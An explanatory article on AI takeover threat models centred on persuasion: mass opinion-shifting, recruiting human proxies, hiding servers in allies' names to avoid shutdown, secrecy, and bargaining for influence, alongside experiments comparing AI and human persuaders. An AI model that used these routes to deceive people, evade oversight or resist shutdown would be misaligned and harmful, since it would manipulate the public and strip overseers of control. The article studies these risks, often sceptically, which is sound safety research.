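# Mass persuasion, manipulation and recruitment of human allies by misaligned AI

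## How could an AI gain power by persuading people?

AI safety researchers have described several threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, in which the AI gains power by getting people to believe, obey or help it. These threat models differ mainly in whom the AI tries to influence. It might shift the opinions of millions, build a devoted following, persuade individuals to run errands for it, become an indispensable adviser to a president, or turn its opponents against one another.

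Writers on AI risk have discussed whether an AI could gain power by persuading people since at least 2002, and they still disagree about how much it matters. Some rank persuasion among the most dangerous abilities an AI could have. Others think people are much harder to persuade than these scenarios assume, or that an AI strong enough to take power would have little use for human helpers.

### Terms and units

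A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains power over human affairs that people cannot reverse. An AI that talks a company into a bad contract has gained something, but this is not a takeover, because a court or a new manager can undo the contract. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end state of a takeover a "decisive strategic advantage", which *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* explains as a position in which humans cannot prevent the AI from doing as it wishes.

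Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. It includes manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates the two, so deceiving someone does not count as persuading them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" to cover lying, relationship-building, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. The broad sense is more useful here because an AI seeking power could mix honest and dishonest methods, and the line between them is blurry. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as an example. An adviser can mislead without lying by reporting six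 true findings in favour of a plan and omitting a seventh that shows it would fail.

Researchers commonly measure persuasion in percentage points or standard deviations. A percentage-point effect is the average shift on a 0 to 100 scale, or in the share of people choosing an option, compared with a control group. If 40% of a control group back a new tax, and 45% of the people who talked to a chatbot do, the effect is 5 percentage points. A standard-deviation effect is the shift divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how much the answers vary. This lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If people's ratings of the tax from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and the chatbot raises the average from 50 to 55, the effect is 5/25, or 0.2 standard deviations.

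Both units are averages, so they can hide what matters most for takeover, which is how the change is spread across people. The mean rating could rise 5 points because everybody moved 5 points, or because one person in ten moved 50 points and the other nine didn't move. The second pattern is far more useful to an AI looking for accomplices.

### What people can supply

Most obviously, an AI lacks legal standing, so it needs a human to own buildings, sign leases and answer to the tax office. Holden Karnofsky based much of his account of AI takeover on this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined AIs giving human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and asking them in return to rent servers and buy property. A human would officially own the resulting "AI headquarters", which would make it hard for the authorities to spot the danger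 or act on it.

The same arrangement would protect the AI from shutdown. Karnofsky concedes that humans who realised what was happening could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers. Servers kept in a human ally's name, in a place nobody is watching, would survive that. An AI might also survive if its users would protest loudly at losing it. Votes matter for similar reasons. A company's board can vote to withdraw a model and a parliament can vote to ban one, but the members of either can change their minds.

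Persuasion could also give an AI access to physical equipment. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) recalls commanding a company in the US military with roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could disable virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. People operate the equipment, and most of it has no internet connection. Steckler offers this as a reason to doubt takeover, but it also means that an AI that wanted the helicopters would need their crews to cooperate.

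### How the idea developed

The oldest version of this argument concerns a proposal, made around 2002, to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that such an AI would talk its way out. To test this, he played the AI in private online chats of at least two hours, against a volunteer "gatekeeper" who only had to keep refusing to release it. He ran the test in March 2002, staking $10, and again that July, staking $20, and both gatekeepers let him out.

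The rules he then wrote down for later tests banned real bribes and tricks of wording, so the gatekeeper had to decide voluntarily to release the AI. They also kept the conversation permanently secret, so nobody outside knows what he said, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Two runs with small sums at stake are weak evidence. The rules also barred the gatekeeper from consulting friends during the test and left the decision to one person, which is not how real institutions usually work.

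Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists "social manipulation" among the "cognitive superpowers" of a future machine, along with others such as hacking, strategy and inventing weapons. In this account, persuasion is one of many tools available to a system that already outperforms humans at nearly everything.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, asked what would happen if AI became good at persuasion before it gained other advanced abilities. His examples included chatbots tuned to win converts, and "coaches" that listen to a conversation and advise a human on how to win the other person over. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, with an overall decline in how well societies reason, "but not a massive one". He worried that this decline would make societies worse at noticing and solving the problem of AI itself.

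A year later, Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, tried to define a highly competent persuader. In her test, ordinary people are warned that they are about to meet a charismatic AI avatar that can fake video and may be lying, then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them come away trusting it above their other sources of information and continue to do so for days. Barnes also described two easier standards for an AI to meet: a companion with as much sway over someone's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user lets it filter the news. She doubted that short conversations could do much, because our ancestors lived among people who would have gained by manipulating them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to do it. She thought longer contact could do more, since personal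 attention is scarce and expensive when humans supply it, and an AI could supply as much as anyone wanted.

Barnes guessed that the persuasion problem, considered separately from alignment, was about a tenth the size of the standard alignment failure scenarios. She added that perhaps a quarter of those scenarios would involve society-wide persuasion.

Karnofsky added that the AI would not need to be a genius. Using published estimates of computing costs, he calculated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. On that estimate, an AI with ordinary persuasive skill could hold a private conversation with every adult in the United States at once.

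Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the stronger picture in 2025 as co-writers of *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argued that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level. Their example was Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. They noted that companies are trying to build systems that can do anything people do, including navigating social situations, and saw no reason for progress in that skill to stop at our level. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. A year later, the retrospective *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) pointed to an AI that had deceived real people during a test that July.

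The analogy with Go is weaker than it looks. A Go program learns from millions of games that end in a clear win or loss. The cheap training signal for persuasion is what people report just after a conversation, and Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats with paid participants. But people don't always report what they believe, and finding out whether they will act on it a month later takes longer and costs more.

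### The chain an AI would have to complete

All of these scenarios, from the box to the mass movement, require the same six things. The AI must reach people, which means talking to them without its developers or another system filtering what it says. It must also hold their attention, which is difficult. As Tadepalli (2026) writes in the subtitle of *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, AIs can out-debate people, but they "can't make you listen".

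Next, the AI must change a belief, which need not be about the AI or its aims. One of Linch's examples is a general who comes to think that all the other generals support a coup. If enough generals think this, the belief becomes true, even though no one's loyalties or values have changed.

The belief must then lead to action. Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. She thinks the professed beliefs are easier to change and matter less. The AI must also keep its effort secret while people can still stop it. And the influence must last. Barnes notes that this could be easier than it sounds, because the AI only has to make sure people come back before the effect wears off, rather than convert them permanently in one sitting.

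Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and one in 10,000 of them would be willing, in the right circumstances, to help a misaligned AI. That is 100,000 people, about the population of a small city. The threat is harder to carry out than that number makes it look, because each of these requirements could fail. The fractions below account for those failures, but they are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

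| Link | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Willing in principle | 1 in 10,000 of a billion | 100,000 |
| Reach: the AI can talk to them unfiltered | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| Attention: they keep listening | 1 in 2 | 25,000 |
| Belief: they come to think they should help | 1 in 5 | 5,000 |
| Action: they do something | 1 in 10 | 500 |
| Secrecy: they tell nobody | 1 in 2 | 250 |
| Persistence: they are still helping months later | 1 in 5 | 50 |

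Fifty people can't swing an election or control a street, but they could rent many servers, so whether that number is reassuring depends on what the AI needs people for. The number needed varies enormously between routes to power. A campaign to shift public opinion has to change the views of millions of people slightly, while an AI that advises a head of government has to persuade only one person. If that person already consults it every morning, the AI doesn't have to work to reach them or get their attention, and its success depends almost entirely on whether they believe it.

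Secrecy does not really belong in a table like this one, because each of the 250 people who fail at that link has told somebody. Even if recruits were much more discreet, adding more of them would make exposure more likely. If each has only a 1% chance of talking, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99 to the power of the number of recruits, which is about 61% for 50 recruits and less than 1% for 500.

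Finding willing users is also hard. Suppose the AI studies users' conversations and can tell willing users from unwilling ones with 99% accuracy, which would be remarkable. It would correctly pick out 99,000 of the 100,000 willing users, but it would also wrongly pick out 1% of everyone else, or about 10 million people. If it approached everyone it picked out, only about one in a hundred would be willing. The rest might laugh, save the conversation or contact a journalist. The AI could lower the risk by starting with requests so innocent that nobody would think to report them, but it would learn less from each answer.

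Two factors, however, would leave more people at the bottom of the table. Multiplying the fractions treats the links as independent, which they surely aren't, because someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day is probably also more likely to believe it and to return the next day. Recruits can also bring in other recruits.

### How good would the persuader have to be?

Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that persuasion is among the most dangerous AI abilities, though most people in AI safety treat it as one item among many. Linch says that AI persuasion is already within the human range and could soon go well past the best humans. Superhuman manipulation would then be "a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes" to takeover. Tadepalli explains why it could matter early: an AI that can't yet do much by itself might still talk people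 into doing things for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If he is right, there will be a period in which persuasion is such a system's strongest ability.

Linch uses "superhuman" to mean substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. This doesn't involve hypnosis or magic words, and crude threats and simple payment don't count. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that today's systems already beat expert debaters in short text conversations, though Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable power outside experiments. After new evidence in late 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch judged it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would come before AI research is fully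 automated. This somewhat weakens the "earliest" claim, since a system that can do all of an AI company's research may have quicker ways to gain power than persuading people.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an AI discussion forum, argues that even less persuasive skill would be enough. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took over a country using ordinary human abilities, so an AI that merely matched history's most skilled politicians could do it too. It would back "a portfolio of human proxies" and put more effort into those who made progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. A proxy who took power could likewise order people to build the factories and machines an AI would need to operate without them.

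The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend who doubted its argument and raised a good objection. He argued that there is something like an efficient market for power, because many ambitious people are looking for opportunities and easy ones do not last long. He added that a society, unlike software, notices when something odd is happening and pushes back. The essay replies that revolutions happen anyway, that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI can also wait for one.

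That reply relies on a list of people who succeeded. The essay grants that most people with such ambitions fail, and its remedy is for the AI to back many of them at once. But a watchful society would learn from the failures. If an AI backs a hundred would-be strongmen and ninety-five fail, ninety-five aggrieved people know who was helping them. A proxy who succeeds is also a risk to the AI, because he is now a dictator with an army, a secret police and the power to cut off the electricity. The AI would have to keep him persuaded for as long as it needed him.

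Governments would put up the strongest resistance. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, but gives only about 8% to routes in which the head of an AI company does it without a head of government. This is mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are one writer's guesses, and they assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. A misaligned AI would be harder to watch than a chief executive, but it would start without citizenship, a reputation or a lawful claim to anything.

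*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes a way for an AI to gain power in which every step looks fine, so people see nothing to push back against. Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interest, and that the easiest way to do that is for it to be true. An AI that was very good at finding offers that benefit people would be very persuasive without lying. Honest persuasion therefore sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and Binder expects that bound to be well above human level.

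His example is Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate of the 1950s. The post of Democratic leader carried almost no formal authority, and the last two men to hold it had lost their seats. Johnson saw that seniority had left many senators on committees they did not much want. He treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and got senators to swap for places they valued more. He also traded votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him because he had what they wanted and might withhold it next time. An AI could play this role for millions of people at once, and each bargain would teach it more about what everyone wants.

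An AI could gain power through bargains that are each sensible for the person accepting them but disastrous in total. Suppose it offers a million people a favour worth $100 each, and each acceptance raises the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten million. Someone who would pay $1 million to avoid a takeover accepts, because the expected loss from their own acceptance is only ten cents. If all million accept, the chance of takeover rises by ten percentage points, and each of them is worse off by about $100,000 in expectation. One person's refusal would have changed almost nothing. Warnings about deception would not help, because nobody has been deceived.

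Binder thinks competition might limit an AI's influence. Rival AIs would offer better terms and take smaller cuts, and people might have an AI of their own to compare the offers. He isn't confident that this would last, because the AI with the best information would find the best deals and use the proceeds to extend its lead. His argument leaves open whether this kind of influence ever becomes irreversible. Johnson's hold on the Senate depended on senators continuing to want what he could deliver. An AI in his position would have plenty of influence, but it would still need a way to turn that influence into power that people couldn't take back.

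### Would it need allies at all?

Another objection, drawn from work on human dictators, is that even an AI capable of mass persuasion might not need human allies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to work, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by replacing them all with systems loyal to one person. A coup would then need no human supporters. It might not need many machines either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

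Forethought's argument is about human plotters, but it also applies to a misaligned AI. If loyal robots free a general from having to win over his troops, robots controlled by a misaligned AI would free the AI from having to win over anyone. Recruiting people would then add risk without any benefit, because a plot is more likely to be exposed as more people learn of it.

Until those robots exist in large numbers, though, people have to build them, buy them and decide to arm them. Steckler expects this to take a long time, because the US military is slow to replace even obsolete equipment, and he thinks the delay would give the world time to notice the danger. He considers three paths to military power, and two of them depend at least partly on persuasion. An AI could talk people into manufacturing weapons for it, or talk leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. A commenter on *Slightly-Super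 Persuasion Will Do* suggested that an AI might use the delay to convince everyone that the problem of aligning AI was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that can run an economy without people, and only then take over.

So the value of human allies depends on how much time passes between an AI becoming persuasive enough to recruit them and no longer needing them. In 2021 Barnes estimated a 15% chance that her highly competent persuader would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance each for the companion and the assistant, though she called these numbers "very made-up".

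In one of Forethought's scenarios, a human leader stages a coup using AI systems that he believes are loyal but that are secretly misaligned. The coup succeeds, and the systems later take power for themselves, so the leader has helped them without ever agreeing to.

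## Is AI more persuasive than people?

In typed conversations about politics, the best AI systems now change people's minds more than any group of humans tested against them, including champion debaters. This lead is recent and comes from survey experiments with paid participants. These experiments mostly test the belief link in the chain above. They provide less evidence about whether people keep a new belief or act on it, and almost none about whether an AI could get their attention.

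### From parity to a lead

In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments, with 53,977 participants, that compared AI with human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found the two equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. Few of those experiments could have used a modern chatbot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, it found that models and people differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

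The results of the seven studies varied far more than chance would explain, possibly because their designs differed. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. In seven of the 12, the model wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. The experiments compared models with each other but included no human persuaders. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with an estimated gain of 1.6 percentage points from ten times the computing power. The later stages of training, in which a company shapes how a model behaves, could matter more, since two versions of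 GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift them most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. However, the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had a lot of help.

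Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to 10 points, and about one in ten changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Smithsonian magazine reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. The shift in the American election may have been smaller because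 AI persuades least where opinions are already firm, and most Americans in 2024 already had a view of Trump.

An experiment with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the chatbot and human campaign messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 participants. A short video campaign advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and a video advertisement by 5.9. The minimum wage video failed to load, so the researchers took the advertisement's figure from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two samples.

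These numbers look larger than the others partly because they measure how many people switched sides, not how far they moved on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people than the video, which lasted a minute at most. The median conversation ran to seven turns, with more than 600 words from the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues found similar rankings of models in August and November 2025. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive and xAI's Grok usually the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models between them. In November the pooled effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The margins of error are too wide to separate models with adjacent ranks, and newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the ranking doesn't obviously match the models' general ability, which fits the earlier finding that training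 choices matter more than size.

### AI against champions and professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding test of whether AI is more persuasive than people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they conducted four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting the data), covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They released the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November, after a follow-up survey.

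In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a randomly chosen partner, and rated the proposal again. The partner was either a human or an AI trying to change their minds or, for the control group, a chatbot that kept to a non-political subject. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

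The researchers took several steps to give the humans a fair chance. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. The canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, came from a fundraising firm and had each held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

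| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters matched that when the study estimated each person's effect separately. The most persuasive, a debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points.

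The human scores are surprisingly close together. Despite their years of practice, the debaters scored only 3.6 points higher than random members of the public, a smaller gap than AI's lead over the debaters. Fifteen minutes of typing to a stranger probably hides most of the variation in people's persuasive skill, though that variation may really be small. Clinton and Zhou Enlai, Linch's yardsticks, owed little of their persuasiveness to typed messages. Beating every human at this task is therefore weaker evidence of superhuman persuasion than it sounds.

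### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool and two four-hour sessions to use it. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims that could be checked. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

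The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense that it understood them fell about half as much.

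Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, being an AI gave no clear advantage. This fits their 2025 finding that, of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values, the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared it would be AI's great advantage.

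If the number of claims explains the AI's lead, that lead may be hard to extend. The researchers plot claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points. On the same curve, another 4 points would take about 114 claims and roughly three times as much reading. People can't read that much in a short conversation, and few would want to. An AI that was superhuman in Linch's sense would need some other way to persuade people, and these experiments do not show one.

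The handicap changed both length and speed, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims. It's also unclear why claims help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Chen and colleagues, however, found that the same instruction to use facts did not help every model. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations in which the chatbot cited more sources and figures were no more persuasive than the rest. Shifts were much larger in conversations where it urged people to do something, such as call a representative or sign a petition. The urging may not have caused those shifts, because a chatbot may suggest a petition after someone has started to come round. Still, these findings suggest that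 the number of claims may explain why fast writers persuade more than slow ones, without being a general rule of persuasion.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. They also found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that their partner had lied.

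In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Yet methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. One possible reason is that a model runs out of accurate claims when it has to make a great many.

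Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this directly with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Fact-checks classed about nine in ten of these theories as false. The chatbot was free to lie unless the researchers told it to be accurate. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale.

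| Model | Rise when it promoted the theory | Fall when it debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive on average than arguing for falsehoods, but it more often changed people's minds by a large amount. With the safeguards removed from GPT-4o, debunking falsehoods moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, and promoting them moved 7% that far. These large changes matter more than the average for an AI seeking a few committed helpers. Promoting falsehoods still had this effect on about one person in 14 after a single conversation.

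Instructing the model to be accurate cut the promotional effect by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it could still raise belief by choosing true facts that seemed to support it and leaving out their context. A fact-checker reviewing such a conversation claim by claim would find few errors.

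Unlike the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, even though Costello and colleagues told it to promote them and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that resists being used this way. An instruction to be accurate only restrains a model that follows instructions, so it is a defence against people who misuse AI but offers little protection from a misaligned AI that deliberately deceives.

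The new beliefs were fairly easy to reverse. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief fell below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking to the chatbot, and dropped to 10% after the correction. Someone whose confidence changes that much twice in one sitting probably isn't ready to make sacrifices for the belief.

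Most people who came to believe the theory were also reluctant to repeat it, and an AI trying to start a movement would need its converts to speak up. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would publish a post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by less than 9 points even with the most effective models, and those increases could be due to chance.

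### Money and time

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. Much of the gain came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

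Linch thinks the paper oversells this result, because getting someone to give a fraction of a pound may reveal little about how they make real donations. The setting also kept canvassers from using many of their skills, since they normally meet people face to face. Even so, the experiment answers the objection that AI changes only people's survey answers. That objection was plausible because earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations influence political action less than opinion. The researchers therefore told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve.

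In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this survey, but they are unlikely to have analysed the data selectively to get this result.

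Most of the fading in persuasive effects seems to happen early. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after one month. About a seventh was left after ten months, when almost none would have been if the effect had kept shrinking at the same rate. The effects of debunking may last longer than those of other persuasion. Linch points to a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that lasted at least two months.

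How much the fading matters depends on how the AI seeks power. An AI trying to swing an election could hold its conversations in the final week, and even 2 points can decide a close one. Fading would be a bigger problem for an AI that needs a human ally to keep a secret for a year, unless it keeps renewing the effect, as Barnes suggested. The contest with debaters and canvassers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, but an eight-week experiment with an everyday assistant has since examined this.

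### What the experiments leave out

The experiments probably make AI look more persuasive than it is, because participants were paid for their attention. Few people would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, and Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. The 2025 experiments provide a little evidence to the contrary, since participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but stayed for seven on average. But they had already signed up for a survey, so they weren't typical of people scrolling through their phones.

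Participants also heard only from the AI. Outside an experiment, people hear opposing arguments and can ask a friend. A correction quickly reversed belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that hearing from other sources would make a large difference.

Testing persuasion between strangers could understate how persuasive an AI might be to someone who has confided in it every evening for a year. It could also overstate AI's lead over people, because most human influence comes from friends, relatives and colleagues. The AI beat debaters whom the participants had never met, but it is unknown whether it could beat a close friend or relative.

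Short text chats leave out voice and presence, which may handicap people more than AI, and they reward fast typing. A spoken conversation would slow the AI to the speed of human speech, and its lead disappeared when it was held to a human pace. But a short chat also gives an AI no time to learn what a person wants, make itself useful, or wait until the person is vulnerable.

Researchers also hold back in ways that a misaligned AI would not. The contest with debaters used models as released, without extra training in persuasion, and ethics boards limit deception. In a covert experiment on Reddit, which Linch considers unethical but more realistic, chatbots posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. These are reasons to think that experiments understate how persuasive AI is, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world. Linch places current systems somewhere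 between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in persuasiveness.

The experiments' low stakes are their most serious limitation for judging takeover risk, and suggest that the results overstate how persuasive AI would be. People risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy they had barely considered. The most that any of these experiments asked participants to give up was £1, whereas the human ally in Karnofsky's scenario would have to answer to the authorities for an AI's headquarters.

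## Why do sceptics think mass persuasion is weak?

In the 1940s, political scientists began to argue that campaigns and mass media change few minds, an idea known as "minimal effects". Most later reviews rejected it, but field experiments have since revived it. Sceptics of AI persuasion rely on those experiments and on a theory from cognitive science about why people are hard to fool.

### Vigilance

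*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people must be fairly good at judging what to believe, because they depend on what others tell them. Listeners want true and useful information, but speakers do best by saying whatever has the effect they want, true or false. If people believed everything they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and people would stop listening. People therefore check whether a message is plausible and whether its source is competent and honest, which Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance.

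People can trust others while staying vigilant. They walk calmly through a crowded street because they pay some attention to where others are going, and they grow more alert when someone looks careless or aggressive.

Some experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people believe first and check later. His team showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer believed them automatically. If that is right, people should be easiest to persuade about things that don't affect them,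 and many of the policies in the AI experiments probably didn't affect the participants.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote that paper, argued at greater length that people are not gullible in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people more often reject true information than accept false information. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have all heard the correct account. In his view, the false beliefs that do spread mostly fit what people already think or carry little risk for those who hold them. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents keeps quiet for fear of losing their job, whereas people who say the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks announce it freely, which suggests that they don't really expect the agency to harm them. An AI that spread beliefs of this sort would gain many sympathisers, but few of them would help it.

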